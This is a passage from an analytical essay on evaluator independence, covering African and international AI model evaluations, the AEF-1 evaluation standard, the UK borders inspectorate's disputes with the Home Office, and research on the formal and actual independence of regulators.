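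Uhura is a clearer case of authority over design alone. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its findings, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended its access. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial, as they did for every other African-designed project that ran models without full control of the infrastructure.

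They concede that part of this pattern follows from their definitions, because they define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests. They think the cases still show that design authority alone never raised independence above partial. This seems to give the cases too much credit. The scale defines "partial" as control over design and publication with infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, and it reserves "high" for teams that also control execution, so a team without infrastructure authority could not have scored above partial.

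The results that could have come out differently are more informative. Teams rarely controlled both, and a lack of hardware was not always what kept African institutions out. Researchers in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to test a model for reading foetal ultrasound scans on images from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals collected the scans but had no part in the design or analysis. According to Adan and colleagues, the hospitals lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to evaluate the model themselves, which more computers would not have provided.

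The ratings also measure vulnerability, not whether any provider has changed a result or punished a critic. An evaluator with partial independence may publish honest findings and then be unable to test the next version of the model.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint tests

Poverty could explain the African results, so Adan and colleagues also looked at public AI institutes, most of them in rich countries. These institutes belong to an international network, now abbreviated NAAIMES. According to its guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), the network began in November 2024 and includes nine countries and the European Union. It has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) in July 2025.

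There are 29 records, one for each member's part in each exercise, because the United States did not take part in the third. Seven are essentially blank because the pilot's report names only the three institutes that led the pilot. In the other records, the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its institute marked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the software tools they needed. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Kenya was one of four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading it. The other three, from France, South Korea and Australia,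 also ran models, but there is no record of Kenya doing so.

Canada's record is similar, although it is a rich country. Its institute worked on Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise and on Farsi in the third, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results, but there is no record of it running a model in either. In the third exercise, by contrast, the European Union's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests but did not help to design them. National income therefore does not explain who ran the models. How the exercises divided the work explains it better, though the published reports do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger part.

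In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model doing the scoring, and disagreement was generally worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools, but they do not claim that this lack of control caused the errors. Scorers may be worse in some languages regardless of who is in charge, since in the second exercise the automated scorer disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan had helped to lead the exercise and had run its own tests.

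Still, a Kenyan team that could rerun the tests with a different scorer would learn more about the errors than one that could only report them. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on best practice, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects to make evaluations more comparable. Comparable results are useful, but they will all contain the same errors if every institute adopts a scorer that misreads Kiswahili.

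The study has other limitations. Its twelve projects are too few for statistical conclusions and are not a representative sample of African work. Contracts with providers are mostly secret. Official reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a task with no record may still have happened. Two of the three joint exercises are also counted among the African projects because Kenya took part in them, so the second half of the study does not independently confirm the first.

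### AEF-1

AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for third-party AI evaluations, is the closest thing to a common standard for these arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that test AI systems, issued it in 2025. Its lead drafter, Conrad Stosz, now chairs the Forum and is head of governance at the AI research non-profit Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

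AEF-1 deals with access, resources, autonomy and openness about methods. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. The evaluator needs enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests thoroughly. It must decide the scope and method of the evaluation and how to present the results. The company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators can publish with their results a checklist that covers potential conflicts of interest, such as shareholdings.

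The standard is useful because it separates conditions that a vague claim of independence combines. A reader can see, for example, that an evaluator chose its own methods but had access for only a week. Adan and colleagues compared eight African evaluations with AEF-1 and found that none had documented every condition, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and were limited by funding rather than by a provider.

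Bak-Coleman (2026), a sharp critic of the standard, says in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. The checklist covers staff who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but has no specific question about people who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it, or are discussing a job there. He cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the employment question was "No". He links to the assessment's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have volunteered more than the checklist required, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the job talks.

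Other fields close these gaps with fairly simple rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. American heart associations extend their rules to ties with competitors of the company whose product is under discussion. Members with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1's rule on control would not stop an AI company from controlling an evaluator that tests its rival, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the company held. AI Evaluator Forum's later letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that no frontier AI company should own or govern evaluators who work inside AI companies, which would cover a rival too.

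In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman also objects to who wrote the standard. He argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share donors and personnel with one another and with the AI industry. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and people who have never tested a frontier model would probably write a worse standard. The overlap is a better argument for strict disclosure rules than for rejecting the standard. Adan and colleagues worry instead that organisations with plenty of infrastructure may write rules that poorer evaluators cannot meet.

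AEF-1's deeper limitation is that it assesses one evaluation at a time. An evaluator can satisfy every condition and still soften its report because it wants access to next year's model. Bak-Coleman makes this criticism, and Adan and colleagues also think a fair test of independence must include whether the evaluator can carry on afterwards.

### What can safely be borrowed

Whether the lender can take a resource back at will matters more than who owns it. Adan and colleagues use roughly this test. They count a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but not free cloud credits that the provider can cancel. By the same reasoning, the OBR's statutory right to information gives it more security than many evaluators get from equipment rented on a short contract.

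The table suggests terms for each resource, assuming the least comfortable case, in which the lender has an interest in the result.

| Resource | Is it safe to borrow? | Terms to insist on |
|---|---|---|
| Offices, payroll and ordinary computing | Usually | Enough notice to find a replacement |
| Secretariat | With safeguards | The chair helps to choose and appraise the staff, and members can commission their own papers |
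| Data | Often unavoidable | A legal right to ask, and a duty on the holder to volunteer what matters |
| Models and specialist computing | With safeguards | The evaluator can inspect the method, change the assumptions and order another run |
| Access to the thing under evaluation | Unavoidable | A fixed term that an unwelcome finding cannot shorten |
| Scoring rules, the final text and the decision to publish | No | The evaluator controls these itself |

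An official on loan to a committee's secretariat has a strong reason to soften criticism if they expect to return to the team whose project is under review. A different department could lend the staff instead, or the official could agree not to go back to that team for a few years. Either solution can make it harder to get the most knowledgeable official, who often comes from that team. If a committee cannot do without that person, it can at least have someone else draft the conclusions.

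The duty to volunteer data should be specific. A department that must disclose everything relevant can bury an evaluator in documents or argue later about what was relevant. The duty is easier to enforce if it lists the figures the department must hand over before each evaluation and requires a named official to sign a statement that the list is complete. Under that rule, the Treasury could have stayed silent in 2024 only if an official had signed a false statement.

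It also helps to own a little equipment. Sunbird's study needed about 20 hours of processor time, and the Barcelona team used one graphics card, so independent checks do not always need much computing power. An evaluator that borrows most of its computing could rerun a random sample of its tests elsewhere. A lender that does not know which tests are in the sample risks being caught if it interferes with any of them. This works for models that anyone can download, such as the two that Singapore tested in the second joint exercise. It is much less useful for a model that runs only on its developer's own computers, because the developer supplies both the original result and the check.

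## To whom does it answer?

An evaluator that borrows its staff and data needs protection from those who lend them, but someone must also be able to challenge the evaluator. Its members may waste money, negotiate for a job with a company they are assessing, or get a finding wrong. Each failing calls for a different kind of accountability, and different people are entitled to demand it.

### Money, conduct and judgement

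The body is accountable for its spending to whoever funds it, usually a legislature, which can require it to show that it spent the money lawfully and sensibly. An auditor checks this. Whoever appoints the members has a fair claim to enforce the rules on how members and staff behave, including those on declaring interests and keeping secrets. But if the appointer also runs the organisation under evaluation, someone outside that organisation should establish the facts.

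An evaluating body accounts for its judgement by giving reasons for its findings and correcting any that are wrong. Anyone affected by a finding can ask for the reasons. Only people who know the subject and have no stake in the answer can properly decide whether the finding is sound, so those who fund the body or appoint its members are often badly placed to do so.

If an evaluator sits inside a department, the department usually answers for the evaluator's spending. In Britain, each department's most senior official answers personally to Parliament for the department's money, including any spent by a committee without its own accounts. Mabbett explains that in New Zealand a department's chief executive is responsible for all the department's work, and that a department hosting a smaller agency also administers the agency's funds.

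It is sensible for a government official to account for the board's spending, since a board of nine part-time members does not need a finance director. But an official who may have to defend that spending before a parliamentary committee will want a say in it. If the official's department is also the one under evaluation, it can cut the evaluation budget and justify the cut as good financial management. Mabbett distinguishes accountability from control, and an audit after the money is spent can provide accountability without giving the department control.

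### What each instrument can correct

| Instrument | What it can correct | How it can become pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement | Confusion over who supplies, approves and pays for what | The host treats it as a list of things that need permission |
| Annual report | Overspending, inactivity or neglect of part of the remit | A minister who controls its release holds it back |
| Hearing before the legislature | Poor explanations, from the evaluator or its host | Members attack a finding because it hurts their party |
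| Publication rule | Secrecy | Whoever controls the date delays bad news |
| External quality review | Weak methods and repeated errors | The host picks hostile reviewers |
| Complaint or appeal | A mistake in one finding, or unfair treatment | A large organisation contests every criticism |
| Judicial review | An unlawful or irrational finding, or an unfair procedure | The evaluator avoids findings that would be expensive to defend |

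A framework agreement is not normally a contract, so it works only while both sides want it to. Hearings are more robust because legislators can question the evaluator about its findings and the department about how it treats the evaluator. Departments sometimes use independence as a reason to avoid this scrutiny. When members of the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee asked to watch an immigration inspection, the Home Office, which was the department under inspection, refused in order to "preserve the independence of the inspectorate", according to Civil Service World's *Home Office vetoes MPs' request to attend immigration inspection*. The inspector was surely better placed than the Home Office to judge whether the MPs would interfere with the inspection.

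External review can be cheap. Britain's borders inspectorate has an unpaid advisory group of academics, judges and refugee specialists, which commissions experts to check the Home Office's information on the countries that asylum seekers come from. The Home Office responds to each expert's recommendations, and officials and reviewers then meet to discuss their disagreements. Bolt (2025), in *Annual Report for the period 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025*, puts the cost of these reviews at £3,600 for the year. An evaluator could have its own findings reviewed in the same way.

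Complaining to the evaluator costs little, but the evaluator then judges its own work. Judicial review is independent, but the judge asks only whether the body kept to its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a rational body could reach. In August 2017 the High Court quashed a report by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, that had rated Durand Academy in south London inadequate. The judge thought it unfair that Ofsted's complaints procedure did not let the school dispute that rating. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in December 2018 because it considered the process fair as a whole, and neither court decided whether the school was inadequate.

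Fighting a legal claim costs money even when the claim fails. A body without a budget needs its host to pay the lawyers, and a host that dislikes the finding may not defend it very hard.

### The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration

The Home Office runs Britain's border controls and immigration system. It also funds and staffs the inspector who reports on them, and decides when those reports appear. Parliament created the inspector's post in the *UK Borders Act 2007*. The Home Secretary appoints the chief inspector, who cannot be a government employee when appointed, and can dismiss the inspector under the terms of appointment. The Home Secretary sets a limit on the inspector's spending each year. The Act lets the inspector appoint staff, but by agreement all of them are Home Office civil servants. According to Bolt, then interim chief inspector, the letter setting the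 £2.1 million budget for 2024–25 was dated 22 July 2024, nearly four months into the financial year.

Section 50 requires the Home Secretary to lay before Parliament the inspector's annual report and any report the Home Secretary has requested, but it sets no deadline. The Home Secretary may omit material if publication would harm national security or might endanger someone. In 2014, without any amendment to section 50, the Home Secretary also took control of publishing all the inspector's other reports and promised to lay each one within eight weeks of receiving it, provided both Houses were sitting.

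The Home Office has mostly broken that promise. It published none of the 14 reports it received in 2019 on time, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office misses target on publishing independent reports* (2020). By July 2022 it had met the deadline for two of the 12 reports submitted by the next inspector, David Neal (Markson, 2022). In 2023–24 it met the deadline for three of 21, and the average wait was 18 weeks and the longest 44, according to Civil Service World's *Immigration watchdog urges Home Office to address continued delays to inspection reports*.

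Publicity sometimes helped get reports published. In a 2022 ICIBI statement, *Chief Inspector increasingly frustrated with Home Office publication delay*, Neal complained that the Home Office had held his report on small boats crossing the Channel for nearly five months. The report came out within days.

The Home Office told the UK Parliament that it sometimes needs more than eight weeks to respond because the recommendations are complex or important. That is a good reason for a late response, but it does not explain why the report itself has to be delayed.

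### The dismissal and the batch of reports

In February 2024 Neal told the *Daily Mail* that hundreds of high-risk flights were landing in Britain without checks by border officers. The Home Office accused him of putting "misleading data into the public domain". According to Civil Service World, he replied that there was a strong public interest in the information and that the department was not publishing his reports.

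The home secretary dismissed Neal on 20 February, a month before his term ended. Cleverly (2024), in *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration*, told Parliament that Neal had breached his terms of appointment and lost the home secretary's confidence. According to Heale, in *Home Office sacks immigration inspector after border claims*, the prime minister's office had reportedly already blocked a second term for Neal, although his predecessors had each served two.

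Cleverly had a respectable argument, because inspectors see sensitive information and one who goes to a newspaper bypasses the Home Secretary's decision about what is too dangerous to publish. But Neal could not publish his reports himself, and the department had repeatedly broken its promise to publish them on time. He lost his job within days of his interview, though the department had faced no formal penalty for years of missed deadlines.

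The dismissal also conflated accountability for conduct with accountability for judgement. The Home Office, whose border checks Neal had criticised, decided both whether he had broken his terms of appointment and whether his figures were misleading. Rutter (2024), in *David Neal's sacking shows why independent inspectors need more powers*, argues that the episode exposed flaws in the model of independent oversight and has lessons for other inspectors.

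On 29 February, nine days after Neal's dismissal, the Home Office released a large batch of his reports at once. UK Parliament's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration* (2024) records that Diana Johnson, who chaired the Home Affairs Committee, told the Commons there were 13. An inquiry into the murder of Sarah Everard reported the same day, and the government also published new asylum statistics. A spokeswoman for the prime minister said the government had wanted to publish the reports as swiftly as possible after due diligence. Johnson complained that no inspector was in post to explain them, according to The Sunday Post. Releasing them together probably reduced the attention each received, whether or not anyone intended that.

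The post stayed empty until 3 June. In March a minister assured Parliament that the office's work, including inspection activity, could continue during the vacancy (Tomlinson (2024), in *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration*). But Bolt found that the inspectorate had been unable to finish its current inspections or begin new ones. Under the Act, only the chief inspector has the duty to report, so the vacancy held up the work of an organisation of about 30 people.

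### What has changed since

The Home Office published reports faster for a while. In 2024–25 it published six, five of them within eight weeks. The sixth took 13 weeks by Bolt's count, but 18 passed between its submission and publication, so he presumably left out some of the time when Parliament was not sitting. In September 2025 Bolt said that the next two had taken nine and ten weeks. He also said, according to ICIBI, that the new budget could no longer pay for the inspectorate's agreed staff of 30.

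The delays then became worse than under Neal. In March 2026 three reports from the previous year were still unpublished. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Letter to the Home Secretary* (2026), the committee's new chair, Karen Bradley, called this unacceptable and said it was "highly unusual" for an inspectorate to lack the power to publish its own reports. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied that the department does not publish until "necessary assurance processes are complete", according to EIN's *Home Affairs Committee “extremely concerned” over Home Office delay* (2026). By mid-April six reports were unpublished. ICIBI's *Current inspections* (2026) shows that the Home Office released five of them together on 25 June, the oldest after a wait of 58 weeks.

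John Tuckett, who became chief inspector in autumn 2025, has not contested the arrangement. "That's how the system works", he told a magazine, adding that there were arguments for and against it. He has tried to build a more cooperative relationship with the Home Office, which may get him documents faster. But his calm is weak evidence that the system works, because an inspector who knows how Neal's public complaints ended has good reason to be tactful.

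### When the evaluator is slow

The Home Office was responsible for only part of the wait. The inspectorate also took a long time to finish its reports, as its own records show.

| Inspection | Start to submission (inspectorate) | Submission to publication (Home Office) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with migrants who lack permission to stay | About 8 months | 58 weeks |
| Administrative reviews | About 6 months | 36 weeks |
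| Overstayers | About 7 months | 35 weeks |
| Asylum casework | About 9 months | 16 weeks |
| Refusals and cancellations of permission to enter | About 7 months | 10 weeks |
| UK–France agreement on dangerous journeys | About 4 months | 17 weeks |
| Benefits of the new border and immigration system | About 4 months | 8 weeks |

The inspectorate took more than twice as long to inspect asylum casework and write its report as the Home Office took to publish it. If a finding arrives nine months after an inspection begins, officials may have already changed the procedures it describes, and ministers can then dismiss it as out of date.

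Tuckett's remedy was to shorten the inspections. He told the magazine he wanted to move away from ones that took six or seven months to produce a report. The bottom two rows of the table show inspections that began under him in spring 2026. A third, on how the Home Office works with local authorities on asylum accommodation, began in April and reached the Home Secretary on 27 August, according to ICIBI. All three took between four and five months.

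Three inspections are a small sample, and some subjects are simpler than others. Shorter inspections may also examine fewer case files. The Home Office was partly responsible for the slowness because, as Bolt complained, it often supplied late documents and incomplete or incorrect data. Still, the inspectorate evidently could have worked faster. It already had 10-, 30- and 40-day formats, but Bolt used the standard 100-day format for all his work in 2024–25 because he thought it suited the subjects best.

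Under the Act, nobody outside the inspectorate could overrule that choice. This was probably right, since an evaluator that cannot choose its own methods is not very independent. But it meant the problem could not be fixed until a new inspector with different views took over. In the meantime, outsiders could only compare the dates and ask about them.

### Correcting an evaluator without punishing it

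A minister with more power over the inspector could have ordered shorter inspections, but also gentler ones. Taking powers away from the minister would protect an inspector who was careless with figures as much as one like Neal. The conflict is worst when the same person can dispute a finding and dismiss whoever made it. It eases if different people hold those powers, or if corrections can only be made after publication.

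Before finishing a report, the borders inspector sends the Home Office a draft so that it can check for factual errors. In 2023–24 officials used this accuracy check to press for different conclusions, according to Civil Service World. A year later Bolt still noticed attempts to "tone down criticisms", though he thought the process could cope with them. The check is an easy way to catch real mistakes, but it is open to abuse, mainly because it is private. If the inspector published the department's comments and his replies with the report, officials could still correct errors but would be embarrassed to ask for softer wording.

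The security exemption has worked better. Only one of the six reports published in 2024–25 had passages removed, mostly about how well different methods detect people hiding in vehicles, and Bolt accepted the reasons. The Home Secretary also agreed that officials should raise security concerns about a passage before the report is final, so that the inspector can try rewording it.

A fixed publication date would help most with the delays. The inspector could publish each report eight weeks after submitting it, leaving out any passages the Home Secretary had by then removed on the two grounds in section 50. The department could add its response when it was ready. If that was after publication, newspapers might not report it, but the department would have had eight weeks to prepare it.

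Few evaluators have a reliable way to correct a wrong finding. Neal's dispute with the Home Office over unchecked flights was partly about data, and a statistician who answered to neither side could have checked the figures and published the result. A similar reviewer could recheck a sample of an evaluator's findings each year, much as human rights institutions review one another. Corrections should appear next to the original finding so readers can see what changed.

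Small bodies can handle only so much review. Mabbett describes New Zealand's efforts to reduce the "accountability overload" that came from splitting government work among too many agencies, but warns that these efforts might make important decisions less transparent. The borders inspectorate had 27 staff in March 2025, and answering reviewers takes time away from their inspections. Rechecking a sample would take much less of their time than defending every report.

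## Do legal guarantees of independence change how bodies behave?

The White House ignored a legal guarantee when it dismissed inspectors general without notice in 2025, but one case doesn't show how often such guarantees work. Political scientists have scored the guarantees that protect dozens of regulators and compared the scores with how governments treated the regulators' leaders. They have found a modest effect in Western Europe, but mostly among bodies with their own budgets and staff.

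### Scoring a body on Gilardi's index

Much of the European research uses an index of formal independence that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, applied it to 106 regulators in 17 countries and seven fields, from electricity to food safety. He asked officials factual questions about their regulators' statutes and sorted the answers into five groups, each worth a fifth of the index score.

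To see how a body without assets would score, suppose a parliament appoints the chair and members of a Reservoir Safety Panel for single seven-year terms. The law says the panel is independent, requires its members to be independent, and bars them from other government posts. Nobody may dismiss them over policy. The panel can only advise, and it sends an annual report to the government and parliament for information only. A ministry pays its bills, lends it staff and organises its office.

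| Group | Scores for the invented panel | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Length of term 0.80, appointer 0.50, dismissal 0.67, other offices 1, renewal 1, independence required 1 | 0.83 |
| Members | The same six items and scores | 0.83 |
| Relations with government and parliament | Independence stated in law 1, duties to government 0.67, duties to parliament 0.67, nobody can overturn its decisions 1 | 0.84 |
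| Money and organisation | Source of budget 0, control of budget 0, internal organisation 0, staffing 0 | 0 |
| Powers | Advice only 0 | 0 |
| **Whole index** | | **0.50** |

The panel owns no assets and makes no binding decisions, but it scores above Gilardi's average of 0.41. That average is low partly because about a fifth of his cases were ministries that regulated directly and scored zero. Without them, it would be about 0.52. The highest score was 0.83. The panel also gets a generous mark for decisions that nobody can overturn, since it has no binding decisions to overturn. With a zero on that item, it would score 0.45.

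Most of the panel's score comes from the rules on its chair and members. The total would fall to 0.19 if a minister appointed them for renewable four-year terms and could dismiss them at will, and if they could hold other government posts and were not required to be independent.

The index doesn't measure whether a body has access to what it evaluates or control over publication. A panel that may enter any reservoir would score the same as one that the owners can turn away.

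Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, concede that the scoring is to some extent arbitrary. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*, instead tried to derive the weights from data on 175 agencies. They assumed that each agency has an underlying level of formal independence and estimated how closely each legal provision tracks it. The method of appointing an agency's executives and the scope of its powers were both unrelated to the other protections.

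In the version of this measure that they used in later work, a rule on whether the agency's head may hold other public offices has a weight of 1.52, while the source of funding and control over staff each have a weight of 0.13. A low weight means only that knowing who funds an agency is a poor guide to the rest of its statute. A ministry that provides all of an agency's funding could still have a great deal of influence over it.

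### Protected members and protected decisions

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, commissioned a sourcebook on the structure of the executive branch. ACUS's *Agency Structure Codebook* records 61 features of 107 agencies' statutes as they stood in July 2012. Two people coded each statute and settled any differences.

Some of the legal rules for these bodies are very specific. One of the fifteen members of the board that oversees national volunteering programmes must be between 16 and 25 years old, and no two governors of the Federal Reserve may come from the same reserve district. Rules such as staggered terms and the right to go to court without the Attorney General matter more for independence.

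The text of a statute can be a poor guide to the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute does not protect its members from dismissal, but federal courts had recognised such protection. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a statute may also contain protections that courts will not enforce.

Selin (2013) extended the American data to 321 agencies and bureaus. According to her *What Makes An Agency Independent Codebook*, these were 107 agencies with Senate-confirmed leaders and 214 bureaus within them. She recorded 50 features of each and used a statistical model to estimate independence on two scales. One measures limits on appointing an agency's main decision-makers, and the other measures limits on political review of its policies.

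An agency can be high on one scale and low on the other because Congress may restrict who serves without restricting who reviews their work. Suppose the members of a commission need expert qualifications and serve fixed, staggered terms, but must send their draft rules and budget requests to OMB, the President's budget office, before anyone else sees them. The President would struggle to replace the members quickly but could fairly easily delay their work. The Federal Aviation Administration has some protection of the opposite kind, because it belongs to the Department of Transportation but a statute lets it bypass OMB's review of its budget.

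The distinction between protecting members and protecting their decisions is useful for evaluators too. Protecting the members of the Preventive Services Task Force from dismissal, for example, would not protect their ratings. A single score for independence would not show this difference.

### How long chief executives last

To find out whether formal independence makes a difference, Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, needed a measure of actual independence that they could apply to many regulators. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 Western European agencies and calculated two numbers for each agency:

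- **Vulnerability** is the share of changes of government after which the agency changed its chief executive within six months.
- **Turnover** is one divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stayed.

After putting both on a common scale, they combined them:

actual independence = 1 − (vulnerability + turnover) / 2

Greece's financial markets regulator, for example, changed its chief executive after one of five changes of government, so its vulnerability score was 0.2 before rescaling. On that occasion, in 2004, it lost its whole board.

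Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with stronger legal protection had more secure chief executives, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (a typical difference between agencies) was associated with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The strength of a country's rule of law mattered about twice as much. Chief executives were also more secure where more parties or institutions could block a government's actions. How much politicians cared about the policy area made no detectable difference.

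A statute can do little alone, as the comparison between Greece and Germany illustrates. To make its regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have needed both as much respect for law as Norway and one of the strongest agency statutes in the sample. Hanretty and Koop are still fairly optimistic, because a parliament can amend a statute much more easily than it can improve the rule of law. That seems a fair reason to draft statutes well, provided nobody expects too much from them.

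The result is also fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the link appears only after adjusting for differences such as the rule of law, possibly because countries where politicians interfere more write stronger statutes. Italy's regulators had some of the highest formal scores and Germany's some of the lowest. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level.

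A more basic objection is that an obedient chief executive may also keep the job for years. Hanretty and Koop reply that only 26 people in their sample served for 12 years or more, and that 18 of them led agencies that had never changed their chief executive soon after a change of government. But someone who obeyed every government would also have kept the job, so citing those 18 assumes that surviving a change of government shows independence, which is the point in dispute. The biographies of long-serving chief executives are better evidence. Gordon Borrie, for example, ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour.

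Governments also have reasons for protecting some regulators more than others. Gilardi found that regulators of electricity and telecommunications were about twice as independent on paper as those in fields such as food safety and the environment. He thinks governments use independence to reassure investors, who fear that the rules will change after they have built, say, a power station. A government that wants to reassure investors also has a reason to leave the regulator's chief executive alone, whatever the statute says.

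### Looking inside sixteen regulators

Martino Maggetti studied fewer agencies in more detail. His indicators of actual independence included how often people move between a regulator and politics, how often the two sides are in contact, and how much politicians influence the regulator's budget and internal organisation. He also assessed independence from the regulated industry, which Hanretty and Koop left out.

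*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) examined how far the actual independence of sixteen regulators differed from their formal independence, and what could explain the difference. Gilardi and Maggetti summarise the work as showing that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecommunications regulator had strong legal protection that did not seem to make it independent. Across the sixteen regulators, differences in formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians.

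With only sixteen cases, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether statutes have an effect. It is compatible with no effect and with actual independence rising one for one with formal independence. The individual mismatches are more informative, since even one strongly protected regulator that politicians control shows that legal protection is not enough to make a regulator independent in practice.

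Maggetti linked actual independence from politicians to an agency's age, and to strong legal protection combined with many actors able to block a government. The regulators most independent of industry were active in European networks of regulators, which gave them information and potential allies. Hanretty and Koop also tested age but found no significant effect.

### Governments respond by choosing allies

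A government that cannot easily remove people has more reason to be careful about whom it appoints. Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) covers about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 Western European regulators between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as government allies if, for example, they had belonged to a governing party, held office for it or worked for its politicians.

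He ranked the appointments by the agency's formal independence, using only the parts of Gilardi's index that concern the head and the board. In the fifth with the weakest protection, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth with the strongest. The pattern held after he allowed for the agency's size and age and for differences between countries. Allowing for country matters because practices varied enormously. For instance, he found no such appointments in Denmark or Finland.

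Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that politicians who give up formal control try to recover some of it by appointing people who already agree with them. He treats party ties as a sign of political influence, not incompetence, and did not measure what appointees decided in office. A party member with a long, secure term may still be quite independent.

His findings are compatible with those of Hanretty and Koop. A legally protected loyalist will probably stay for a full term, which Hanretty and Koop's method would count as a sign of independence. Legal protection may therefore make an agency independent of the next government by entrenching the current government's choices. American commissions show a similar effect. *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) describes presidents waiting longer and longer to appoint a majority from their own party, while commissioners from the other party stayed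 loyal to that party's agenda.

A statute also does not guarantee that a body will stay independent. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians in Europe have politicised regulators after giving them significant powers over markets.

### Evaluators without a budget

Hardly any of this evidence comes from bodies that own nothing. The European studies cover regulators that write rules, supervise companies and impose penalties. The ACUS researchers included only agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation, which excluded hundreds of federal advisory commissions. Adan and colleagues' study of AI evaluators is an exception, but its definitions partly determine its result.

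Fixed terms and limits on dismissal presumably give the members of an advisory panel some protection in a country whose government usually obeys the law. Ennser-Jedenastik's warning probably applies even more strongly to such a panel, because the members are nearly the whole organisation. A parliament that gives them long, secure terms should therefore be especially careful about who chooses them.

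The effect cannot be assumed to be the same size for a body without assets. It could be smaller, because a minister who cannot dismiss the members can still withdraw their staff. It could also be larger, because a panel with no money or reputation of its own may have only its statute to rely on. And a government has less reason to leave such a panel alone if no investors are watching.

Turnover would also not measure most of the pressure that a supplier can apply. Western Australia could reorganise its Environmental Protection Authority's support staff, and the Home Office could delay an inspector's reports, without replacing anyone at the top. A study of these bodies would have to record how long reports wait for publication, how long seats stay empty, and how much of the requested staff time members receive.

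Researchers could begin with bodies whose legal form changed while their work stayed much the same, such as Hcéres, the French university evaluator. If its reports became more critical of ministry policy after it gained legal personality, that would be some evidence that its new legal status affected its behavior, although its leaders and the government also changed during those years.

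## How are the public bodies that test frontier AI set up?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, and no statute lists its tasks, protects its leaders or entitles it to see a company's models. It would score zero on Gilardi's index of formal independence, as ministries did. AI companies still routinely let it test their models before release.

Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority has a legal mandate but borrows nearly everything else it needs. The British and American AI institutes look like the reverse, with skilled staff and equipment but no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office has that power but is still building the capacity to use it. A new UN scientific panel has neither the power nor the capacity. The table compares the four as of December 2026.

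| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | EU AI Office and its scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Executive decision | Commission decision and the AI Act | General Assembly resolution |
| Who appoints the head | The government | The Commerce Department | The Commission, which also selects the panel | The Assembly appoints the members, who elect two co-chairs |
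| Budget | Roughly £60 million a year, with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget | No income of its own |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very few, under an acting director | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work, plus up to 60 panel experts | 40 members, with help from UN officials |
| Computing | Priority use of public supercomputers | Modest, partly rented | Contractors build many of the tests | None |
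| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand it | None |
| Who decides on publication | Ministers, who mostly leave it to the institute | The Commerce Department | The Commission | The panel |
| Who can act on a finding | Developers, if they choose | Developers, if they choose | The Commission, by order or fine | Governments, if they choose |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

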